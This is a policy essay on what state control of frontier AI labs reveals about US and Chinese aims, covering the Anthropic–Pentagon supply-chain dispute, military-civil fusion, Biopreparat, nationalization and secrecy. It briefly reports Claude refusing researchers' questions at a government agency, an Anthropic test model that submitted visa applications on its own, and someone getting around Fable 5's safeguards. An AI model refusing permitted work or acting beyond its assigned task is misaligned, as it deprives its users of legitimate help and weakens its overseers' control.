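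Other indicators look more military. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency (NSA), to its board in 2024. A year later the Army commissioned technology executives as reserve officers, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports that the NSA was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. It also describes an executive order that sets up voluntary government testing of powerful models for 30 days before release.

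A Chinese analyst could therefore find that several items on Kot's list apply to the American labs. American officials have long treated the army service of Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, as a reason for suspicion, although he left the engineering corps before he started the company. By that standard, a board seat for a former NSA director should also raise suspicion. A military background may mean that the army has placed someone inside the company, or only that the company wanted help selling to the army or guarding against spies.

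Kot cites the China scholar Tai Ming Cheung, who judged that the American system for turning technology into military power was larger and more mature than China's and mixed public and private institutions more deeply. This finding counts against treating such integration as a sign of aggression. The United States began drawing universities and companies into defense work during the Second World War, and it has standing channels for doing so, such as the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology to the armed forces.

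Integration more plausibly reflects how an economy developed and how quickly its army can use new technology than a wish to dominate. If it did reveal a wish to dominate, the finding above would make the United States the more dominance-seeking of the two countries, a conclusion that few of the American officials who worry about Chinese integration would accept. Chinese planners have treated the American defense industry as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s, so some of the integration that alarms these officials is probably copied from the United States.

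### Anthropic and the Department of War

Disputes are useful to outsiders because they expose contract terms that both sides would normally keep private. The most revealing one so far is between Anthropic and what the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, and it began over contract wording. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts it from an appeals court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26.

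Five days later Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The label also threatened the company's business with defense contractors. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the government normally reserves the label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

The department had used two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for the company. She called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under her order the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but could not punish Anthropic by telling contractors to drop unrelated business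 with the company.

On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Washington court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm.

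Much of the evidence the court accepted concerned who has authority over how the model is used. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The department feared that lives could be lost if a model began refusing requests during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and might send updates.

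The exclusion remains in force. *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* (MeriTalk) quotes a department spokesperson as saying that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the company asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and that the government urged the judges on November 18 to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. On November 20 the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, still called Anthropic a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a wider set of uses than the two prohibitions in the court record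 cover.

A foreign analyst can infer little from the demand itself, because any army dislikes the idea that a supplier could veto an operation halfway through, whatever the operation is for. Suppose, again for illustration, that 95% of dominance-seeking states and 80% of security-seeking states would insist on every lawful use. The likelihood ratio is 80/95, or 0.84, so an analyst who started at 50% confidence that the United States seeks security should move only to 46%. A rival can take only limited comfort from the word "lawful", since a government has a large say in its own laws.

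Anthropic's public refusal is better evidence, but it is evidence of constraints on the government. The company sued the government, won one of its two cases and then held a record share sale, which would be strange in a country whose army commanded its labs. American leaders may still have ambitions that a lab could obstruct.

The refusal also did little to obstruct the military. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Adevărul relays a report that it used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's two prohibitions evidently still allowed considerable use in combat. For the uses they ruled out, the department had contracts with three other labs. A veto would reassure a rival more if every capable supplier held the same one and the state had no model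 of its own.

Patell and Guest suggest that a state could reassure rivals with AI systems that refuse to help anyone dominate another country. In the Washington ruling, a US court accepted that a model's tendency to refuse can make it a national security risk to the military that uses it. A government that takes this view will be reluctant to give its armed forces models that refuse orders, even if doing so would reassure a frightened rival.

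### China's military-civil fusion

China's leaders have openly stated their policy of integration. President Hu Jintao proposed "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and Xi made it a national strategy in 2016. In January 2017 China set up a central commission to coordinate it, and that year's national AI plan made fusion one of its core tasks. The aim is to let the armed forces use civilian money, staff, data and facilities, and to let technology flow in both directions.

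China's national strategy and coordinating body count as strong evidence of integration on Kot's list, but he warns against reading too much into either. A government may announce such a strategy because its civilian and defense industries are not working together, while one whose industries already have close ties may not see a need for a slogan. By official figures, fewer than 3.5% of the relevant civilian companies in China took part in military development and production in 2016. Since the late 2010s, Chinese officials have used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less and spoken of an "integrated national strategic system". An analyst who only counted mentions of the older phrase would conclude that the effort was fading, although Kot thinks the newer plan is more ambitious.

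Procurement records are more concrete evidence. The state formally opened defense contracts to private companies in 2005, and in 2015 the army launched a website for its purchasing notices. Researchers at CSET used such notices to study 343 AI-related contracts from 2020. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, target recognition and software for planning maintenance. Of the 273 suppliers they identified, 60.8% were private technology companies. Two-thirds of these had been founded since 2010, and most were small.

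Most of the army's known AI suppliers were private companies, but that does not mean most private AI companies supplied the army. An American official with a list of army suppliers could easily suspect every Chinese startup, even if only a few in a hundred had sold to the army. The phone maker Xiaomi challenged its place on a US list of Chinese military companies, and the Pentagon removed the company.

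The private suppliers in the CSET study mostly specialized in intelligent software or sensors, and their contracts predate today's general-purpose models. By 2025, Reuters was reporting army tenders that named models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese lab. Such a tender shows that the army wants to use the model, but it reveals much less about the lab, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and anyone can download them. A contractor in any country could adapt a DeepSeek model for its army without asking the company. Kot, writing in May 2025, found that public evidence linking DeepSeek to the Chinese army was still limited. But the lab's independence is less reassuring when its weights are open, because it cannot stop the army from using a model it has already released.

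The Chinese state has more ways to pressure a reluctant company than Washington has. It holds a special "golden share" and a board seat in a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. In 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, and its chairman, Jack Ma, largely disappeared from public view. After that, other founders would not need a written order to know what officials expected. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company refusing in public, suing the defense ministry and then raising money from shareholders, as Anthropic did. Chinese labs that do not complain about the army's terms may agree with them or may be afraid to object, and an outsider can't tell which.

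The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering" and argues that Beijing has good reasons to limit it. The best labs depend on engineers who could leave, on open research and on commercial customers. A lab that became mainly an arm of the bureaucracy might lose its researchers and fall behind. Restraint would serve China whether it sought dominance or security, since in either case it would want the labs to keep improving. A Chinese lab's day-to-day independence is therefore poor evidence of the state's aims. What happens when the army wants something that a lab does not would be better evidence, but such conflicts seldom become public.

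### Biopreparat

Chinese defense companies sometimes adopted a civilian form for practical reasons. In 2005 a research institute of the state electronics group CETC, which serves the armed forces, formed a joint venture with Harris, an American defense contractor. CETC could attract such partners partly because it behaved much like a commercial company. The Soviet Union used civilian disguise much more extensively in its biological weapons program.

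The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially belonged to the civilian microbiology industry. Some of these sites made real vaccines and antibiotics. The network grew to employ tens of thousands of people, many of whom developed weapons for the army from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

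Anyone with access to Biopreparat's files could have used Kot's company indicators to identify its military ties at once. Military officers held its top posts, and the Ministry of Defense was the customer for its weapons work. But orders and personnel records were secret, so outsiders could check only its ownership. The state owned Biopreparat, but it also owned every bakery and shoe factory in the country, so state ownership gave outsiders no reason to suspect Biopreparat more than any other enterprise.

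Western governments saw warning signs. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people downwind of an army laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons site. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. This laboratory belonged to the army, however, and outsiders missed the scale of the work under civilian cover.

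Biopreparat's civilian cover hid its weapons program from outsiders for about 15 years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment with no convincing civilian purpose, including chambers for testing how germs spread through the air, but their hosts continued to deny that a weapons program existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Later that year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States and gave a fuller account.

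A government that plans to break a treaty has every reason to choose a civilian label, so the label alone should barely change an analyst's view. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, made real vaccines that also served as cover. A frontier lab could likewise serve millions of ordinary customers while a small team adapted its models for an offensive military plan, and outsiders could not detect this from its sales figures. But unlike Biopreparat's scientists, researchers at frontier labs can, at least in the United States, resign, join a competitor and talk to reporters. An army that commanded a lab's research would therefore face a greater risk that someone would expose it, as Vladimir Pasechnik exposed Biopreparat after he defected.

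Revealing who commanded the research did not settle what the state's aims were, either. Many people in the Soviet biological weapons program believed that the United States had a hidden program, although President Nixon had ended the American one in 1969. Alibek wrote that he believed it too, until he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and found nothing. By his account, his superiors still wanted the delegation to report that the Americans were making biological weapons.

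## Nationalization and centralized state projects

State ownership could not help outsiders recognize Biopreparat as a weapons program, because the Soviet state owned nearly all industry. Most frontier AI labs in the United States and China, however, are private companies, so a government takeover of one would be a visible choice. Rivals would learn that the government wanted more control over the technology than contracts and subsidies gave it, but they would still have to work out why.

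### Degrees of state control

Nationalization usually means the state takes ownership of a company. Governments can also control an AI lab in weaker ways, some of which may give a rival more reason to worry than ownership would.

| Degree | What the state gains | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Early knowledge of what a model can do | A statute or rule; growing staff at a testing agency; government evaluators inside labs |
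| Licensing | Power to forbid training or release | A statute; a register of licenses; delayed or canceled releases |
| Equity or a golden share | Profits, votes or a veto, depending on the terms | Company filings; the accounts of a state fund; official seats on a board |
| Compulsory production orders | First call on a lab's chips, staff or services | Published orders; commercial customers who have to wait |
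| Merged national project | Pooled chips and staff; the power to decide what to train | Large budget lines; researchers who change employers together; models that never reach the market |
| Full ownership | The right to appoint managers and to keep or close the business | A statute; payments to shareholders; shares that stop trading |

Licensing is often a safety measure, but it can also reserve a capability for the state. According to *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), Anthropic is promoting a draft bill under which regulators would block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. A state can still use a model it keeps off the market, so the same law would also suit a government that wanted to save the best hacking tools for its own spies.

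When a state holds equity in an AI company, the rights attached to its shares matter more than the size of its stake. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for nonvoting shares, which would pay citizens part of the profits, and for golden shares, which would let a government veto decisions that threatened public safety. Half of a company's nonvoting stock would bring the state a lot of money but no say in the company's decisions, while a single golden share might let it stop a release.

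The main American instrument for compulsory orders is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies fill government contracts ahead of commercial ones. The Biden administration put it to a milder use in 2023, according to the Cairo Review, by requiring developers to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. A foreign analyst who read only that Washington had invoked the act therefore could not tell whether it wanted information from developers or priority in getting chips.

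A government can merge the work of several labs while private shareholders keep the companies, or it can own several labs and let them compete. France nationalized several large industrial groups and dozens of banks in 1982, and Ackerman notes that it paid their owners heavily. State ownership did not make the banks more of a threat to West Germany, and later governments sold most of the nationalized groups and banks back to private investors.

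### Motives and the powers they require

Centralization is consistent with a bid for dominance, since a state that wanted to coerce its rivals would gain by putting its best chips and researchers into one effort, choosing what the model learned to do, and keeping it from everyone else. But leaders might also centralize to keep foreign spies away from model weights, to stop their own labs from racing one another, or to give the public a share of the profits.

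State control, unlike computing power, has at least a rough peaceful baseline, because each peaceful motive requires only some of the powers in the table. To prevent theft, a government needs to set rules for guards, staff vetting and computer security, and perhaps to move the most sensitive work to a protected site, but it does not need to choose the research. To slow a domestic race, it needs a way to hold back every lab at once, through licenses or a merger, and outsiders should then see development slow. To share wealth, it needs only nonvoting shares or a tax.

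An analyst can compare the powers a government takes with those its stated motive requires, and ask what any extra powers are for. If a government says it is taking powers over AI labs to prevent theft, but also tells the labs to build cyberweapons, the stated motive doesn't explain the order to build weapons. The comparison is far from exact, since governments usually have several motives and legislators often grant broad powers because broad laws are easier to draft.

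When a state merges its AI labs, the circumstances matter as much as the powers it takes. Suppose that 20% of security-seeking states and 40% of dominance-seeking states would merge their labs in the next ten years without provocation. An analyst who thought the two aims equally likely and then saw a merger should lower the probability that the state seeks security from 50% to 33%. Suppose instead that a foreign power has just stolen the weights of the country's best model, and that after such a theft 60% of security-seeking states and 70% of dominance-seeking states would merge their labs. The same merger should then lower the probability only to 46%, because most states of either kind would respond to the theft this way.

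### The case for a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Its purpose would be "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or beat people at every mental task. The specific proposals were less drastic than the name suggests and involved no merger or change of owners. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the highest defense priority rating for the supplies they need. In the table's terms, this is procurement backed by compulsory orders.

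*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes a fuller case, based on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Its subject is superintelligence, AI significantly more capable than people at all tasks. Harris and Harris believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Because US agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, China may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than Washington does. In the scenario that worries them most, a US lab gets close to superintelligence, and China copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the lab and has its own companies finish the stolen work.

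If that is right, America's lead in AI is worth little until somebody secures the labs, and competing companies have little incentive to do so, because a lab that slows down to tighten its security may lose to one that does not. Secure buildings and trustworthy chips also take years to produce, so a government that waited for proof of the danger would start too late. This is a good argument for state intervention, although much of the evidence is anonymous testimony that outsiders cannot check. It is a weaker argument for a single project, because the government could impose strict security on several labs without merging them.

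Besides addressing theft, Harris and Harris hope for a "decisive – possibly permanent" advantage over America's adversaries, and they want the project to take part from the start in operations that disrupt similar projects abroad. A Chinese analyst could find both a defensive reason for the project and an offensive plan for it in the three-page executive summary. The proposal is evidence of what two private authors want, and the US government has not adopted it.

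Others would centralize AI for reasons mostly unrelated to China. Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act to take the labs from their owners without compensation, because he thinks a few billionaires should not control a weapon of mass destruction. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, wants the public to own half of each large AI company. Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described a merger as one of three ways that control over advanced AI might develop. He called it the Demis plan, after Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The large labs would join or work under one organization, similar to the European physics laboratory CERN, that would supply models to its member states. Altman also complained to his staff that there were hardly any workable proposals for limiting the speed of AI development.

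From Beijing, the legal steps in Ackerman's takeover and in one meant to beat China could look identical.

### The case against

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected to an AI Manhattan Project. A project of that size would need a vast computing site that satellites could easily spot. They argue that China would not wait for the United States to gain permanent superiority and might sabotage or even attack the site. Strict security clearances would also exclude many of the foreign-born researchers on whom American labs depend. Their objection depends very little on Washington's intentions, because a secret state effort to build superintelligence first would frighten a rival about as much as a bid for dominance, even if American leaders only wanted to protect models from theft.

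The domestic objection to state control is that it would slow AI development. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that a country discovers which ideas work through competition among many companies. An official managing the state's holdings would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He extends this argument to "soft" nationalization through minority stakes, and thinks broad taxes and ordinary regulation could address the concerns behind such proposals.

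If Thierer is right, an intelligent government seeking dominance would let its labs compete without interference and ensure only that it could use the results. If Harris and Harris are right, the same government would centralize at once, before spies stole its lead. How a state treats its labs therefore depends on its leaders' beliefs about efficiency and theft as well as their aims, so the absence of a national project gives a rival little reason to feel reassured.

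### The United States in late 2026

The US government has become more involved with the labs, but it has not merged them or taken one over. President Trump's order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up the voluntary 30-day testing scheme. The director of the NSA decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to be covered. Under one clause, nothing in the order may be read as authorizing a mandatory license.

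Even so, the government restricted the model Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos, later that month. Officials believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards, but the Cairo Review reports that they gave no specifics, and Anthropic considered the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions. Inc. Russia describes the measure as an export restriction, after which Anthropic temporarily closed access to the model. A reader of the June order would have thought that Washington lacked the power to do this. The restriction also fits more than one motive, since a government would limit access whether it feared an accident or wanted to keep the model's abilities from its rivals.

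In June, President Trump said the US government might buy into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). In July, Moon (*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026) relayed a report that Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to public investment funds. A company's offer of shares is poor evidence of the state's aims, particularly when the company wants friendlier treatment. A draft Senate bill that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" is slightly better evidence, although the Cairo Review treats it as contingency planning.

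On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises technical controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the arrangement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method. The accord therefore belongs below the first row of the table. An executive order issued the same day may matter more in the long run, because it gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of superintelligence, which a licensing law would need.

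Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its name sounds military, and he had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael of the Department of War. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The Force's stated task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" and to protect the interests of all Americans.

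The Super Intelligence Force has modest powers so far. It coordinates other agencies and, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes, is not a research laboratory. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on October 15, commissioned a study of AI risks and discussed no new laws or rules. Michael will design a system for labs to report hacks and other failures. The first case was a test model from Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. This is an accident investigator's work, but the reporting system would also give the military an early view of what each lab could do.

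Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* explains that the charter calls for recommendations on what role the federal government should play. They are due in February 2027. American leaders have apparently not yet decided how much control they want, so an outsider cannot yet infer a settled aim from the organization. Clayton's remark that "the risk of not being first is high" is equally consistent with a frightened government and an ambitious one.

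The Genesis Mission comes closest to a national project. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Particle.news' *Trump Launches DOE-Led ‘Genesis Mission’ to Unite Federal Data and Supercomputing* describes a platform that the Energy Department will build to connect national laboratories, supercomputers and federal data for scientific research. The department also runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so a rival has some reason to watch the mission. But the mission pools existing government resources, and the frontier labs remain separate companies. The order sets deadlines of 60 to 270 days but no budget, according to Converge Digest. An analyst could better judge how serious the Manhattan Project comparison is by following what Congress appropriates.

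### China's state investment

China's government has put more of its own money and institutions into AI, though mostly outside the leading developers. State-backed investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in early 2025. State laboratories such as Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen run large computing clusters and train their own models. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, released Wu Dao 2.0, a model with more parameters than any American model known at the time. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since taken the lead, and the government has not tried to move frontier development back into its own institutes.

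The Cairo Review describes the result as an exoskeleton that the state builds around the industry. The agency that supervises China's centrally owned companies is pushing them to invest in computing. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 covers state purchases of computing services, leasing, model evaluation, and national monitoring and dispatch of computing power. A dispatch system can have a purely economic purpose, since it sends work to idle chips. It would also help the state assemble a large pool of chips in a crisis without a takeover that outsiders could observe.

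For this reason, the absence of nationalization is weaker evidence in China than in the United States. Beijing can get much of what it wants through licenses, procurement and private instructions. The Cairo Review expects harsher measures only in unusual conditions, such as a confrontation over Taiwan, a serious accident or an indispensable lab that resisted guidance. Even then, it expects tighter licensing and control of computing before any formal takeover. A formal merger of China's labs would show that these quieter methods had failed or that leaders were preparing for an emergency. It would be weaker evidence of whether they hoped to dominate anyone.

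### Would an American project provoke a Chinese one?

Some critics of an American AI project believe it would be the quickest way to start a Chinese one. The claim comes from one visitor's notes on two weeks of conversations in China in 2024. When the visitor asked what might make the Chinese government take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously, most people said they did not know. One suggestion was a high-profile project led by the US government, especially if its stated goal was American dominance. That is a guess from a small, informal set of conversations that took place before China's recent state investments.

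The history of the atomic bomb supports only part of this claim. Soviet leaders learned from spies early in the Second World War that Britain and the United States were working on a bomb, and they responded with a small program. Stalin gave the bomb the highest priority in August 1945, after the destruction of Hiroshima. The American project's success changed Soviet policy much more than its existence had. In AI, a private lab could cause a similar shock. The Cairo Review lists several conditions that might lead Beijing to take over its labs, including evidence that American or allied labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on companies with other priorities.

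A formal project might also be less surprising than the claim implies. Chinese analysts already treat the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that the US government will put its own needs ahead of a lab's values.

A US project would strengthen anyone in Beijing who already wanted a Chinese one. American advocates already use Chinese spending this way. Harris and Harris argue for urgency in Washington by citing Chinese infrastructure investments worth about $250 billion, adjusted for price differences, which they suggest could be a first decisive move toward a coordinated national strategy. An official in Beijing could presumably cite an American budget for the same purpose. A US project would therefore probably make a Chinese one more likely, but nobody has shown that it would be the quickest trigger.

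If China did respond with a project, American analysts could infer little about its aims from that response. A security-seeking China would have as much reason to follow as a dominance-seeking one, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

### Details that separate the readings

Outsiders can learn little about a state's aims from its mission statement. Nearly every government with a strong AI industry would say it wants to lead the world in AI, and a government planning conquest would be unlikely to announce it. The history of the Manhattan Project suggests that a program's purpose can also change while its organization stays largely the same. The project began because American and British scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near one, but the work continued with largely the same people, sites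 and commander, and the United States used the bomb against Japan.

Whether a program is under military or civilian command is easier to verify, but hardly more informative about the state's aims. An army general, Leslie Groves, ran the Manhattan Project. In 1946 Congress voted to transfer the work to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which then supervised the development of the hydrogen bomb and the production of thousands of warheads. A rival reassured by civilian control would have badly underestimated American capabilities, and would still not have known whether the weapons were for deterrence or coercion.

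Foreign participation can be better evidence of a state's aims, depending on who takes part and what they receive. British scientists' work on the Manhattan Project did nothing to reassure the Soviet Union, and the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 largely ended the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain. CERN is a stronger case because many countries share in running it, and its founding convention bars work for military needs and requires it to make its results available.

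An AI project could resemble CERN while leaving the host country in control. If member states could use the models only through servers in the host country, the host could cut them off at any time. If each member held its own copy of the weights, the host could no longer keep the capability to itself, which would obstruct a plan to dominate the others. Sharing the weights would therefore be harder to fake as a sign of cooperation, but it would also create more places from which they could be stolen. A government worried mainly about theft would have good reason to refuse.

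Outside oversight raises a similar question about what the overseers can stop. Harris and Harris propose checks like those in the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can misuse a superintelligence. Such checks would protect Americans from a reckless president or director but would do little to protect China, because the US government could still act if its officials all agreed. A rival would want overseers who did not share the government's interests and had the power to refuse, but few states have ever accepted such oversight of a strategic technology.

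Suppose that among states that merge their labs, 20% of the security-seeking ones and 2% of the dominance-seeking ones would give other countries their own copies of the weights. The analyst whose confidence that the state seeks security had fallen to 33% after an unprovoked merger should raise it to 83% if the project shares the weights this way, but lower it only to 29% if it doesn't.

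## Secrecy and the treatment of AI as a security matter

Giving other countries copies of a model's weights is about the most open thing a national AI project could do. Outsiders are more likely to see a program that publishes less than it used to. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that foreign physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that the research had become secret because it was being used to develop a bomb.

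### The missing fission papers

In 1940, Flerov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger. The German invasion then halted most Soviet work on atom splitting, or fission, and he trained as an air force engineer. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, he noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume. The Linda Hall Library, an American science library, gives a broader account, in which he found nothing on fission from England, the United States or Germany in two years.

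The dates roughly fit. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that a revealing letter from two Berkeley physicists appeared in the *Physical Review* on June 15, 1940. Within a few weeks a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research, so the silence had lasted about 22 months when Flerov wrote.

Flerov's letter may have had no effect. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* leaves open whether Stalin ever saw it. In October 1941, a Soviet agent had already sent Moscow a British report that a bomb was feasible, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. In the museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*, Holloway says that separate intelligence about German work also reached Stalin, who ordered a small project on September 28, 1942.

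Beria's suspicion was reasonable, because one person could have forged that report. The silence would have been harder to fake, because dozens of physicists would have had to leave their discoveries unpublished and give up credit for them.

Flerov could learn something from the missing papers because physicists normally published whatever they found. When the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi in January 1939 to keep fission work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a foreign research field hides a weapons project. If open publication is normal, 80% of fields with such a project might publish nothing, against 5% of those without one. An absence of papers should then raise the analyst's estimate to 64%. If secrecy is routine, 90% of fields with a project and 70% of those without one might publish nothing, and the same absence should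 raise the estimate only to 12.5%.

Flerov was right about the project, but an analyst who reached his conclusion in the summer of 1940 would have been wrong, because the physicists had censored themselves. At a meeting that April, an American admiral suggested that they impose whatever secrecy they thought necessary, and the government took no action. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, dates the first research contract, for $40,000, to November 1940. A year later the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

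The papers also disappeared because most American physicists had moved to war work of one kind or another. *Time* reported that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice. It also reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", so the policy was not secret.

The silence also revealed nothing about American aims toward the Soviet Union. The physicists who organized it feared Nazi Germany, with good reason. Fermi's measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs showed that carbon would work in a reactor, and he reluctantly agreed to withhold the figure. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and spent the war short of the rare material they used instead.

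### Securitization

A government that starts to treat AI as a security matter will usually talk about it differently too. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard theory of this change in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They call it securitization, the political act of presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. A leader says that something precious, usually the nation, may not survive unless the government sets aside its normal procedures. An audience, such as a parliament or the public, then accepts or rejects the claim. Until the audience accepts it, the claim is only a "securitizing move". The theory does not depend on whether the threat is real.

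When officials call AI a security matter in speeches, an analyst can check whether the state then took exceptional measures. In a national AI program, these could include emergency powers over companies, classification of research, security vetting of staff, and limits on where researchers may travel.

In the United States, attempts to loosen control over the labs have often followed security warnings about AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that American and Chinese officials and companies use the language of national security to resist regulation. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban said that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate, the audience for this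 securitizing move, rejected it and removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Abiri writes as an advocate of regulation, and a company can sincerely fear China while also wanting fewer rules. Still, the warnings were part of a lobbying campaign, which makes them a poor guide to American military plans.

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng argues that Beijing presents AI as a security matter partly to mobilize local governments, companies, scholars and the public behind its national plan. Old anxieties about falling behind foreign technology make the message persuasive. A speech calling AI vital to the nation is meant for provincial officials, who learn from it where to spend money, so a foreign analyst learns much less from it.

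A government's language is also weak evidence of its aims. If 90% of dominance-seeking states and 80% of security-seeking ones would call AI vital to national survival, an analyst who is 50% confident that a state is security-seeking should still be 47% confident after hearing its government say this.

Rules are better evidence than speeches because they constrain people and usually hurt someone the government would rather not hurt. A lab whose work is classified, for example, loses customers and foreign staff. Rules can also change in the opposite direction from the rhetoric. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration talked even more about winning the AI race, yet it announced in May that it was scrapping the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect.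 An analyst who followed only the speeches would have expected tighter control. The NSA director's new role in deciding which models need government testing and the restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 are later signs that Washington has begun to treat some models as security matters.

Even so, a frightened government would adopt many of the same rules as an ambitious one.

### Papers, contracts and people

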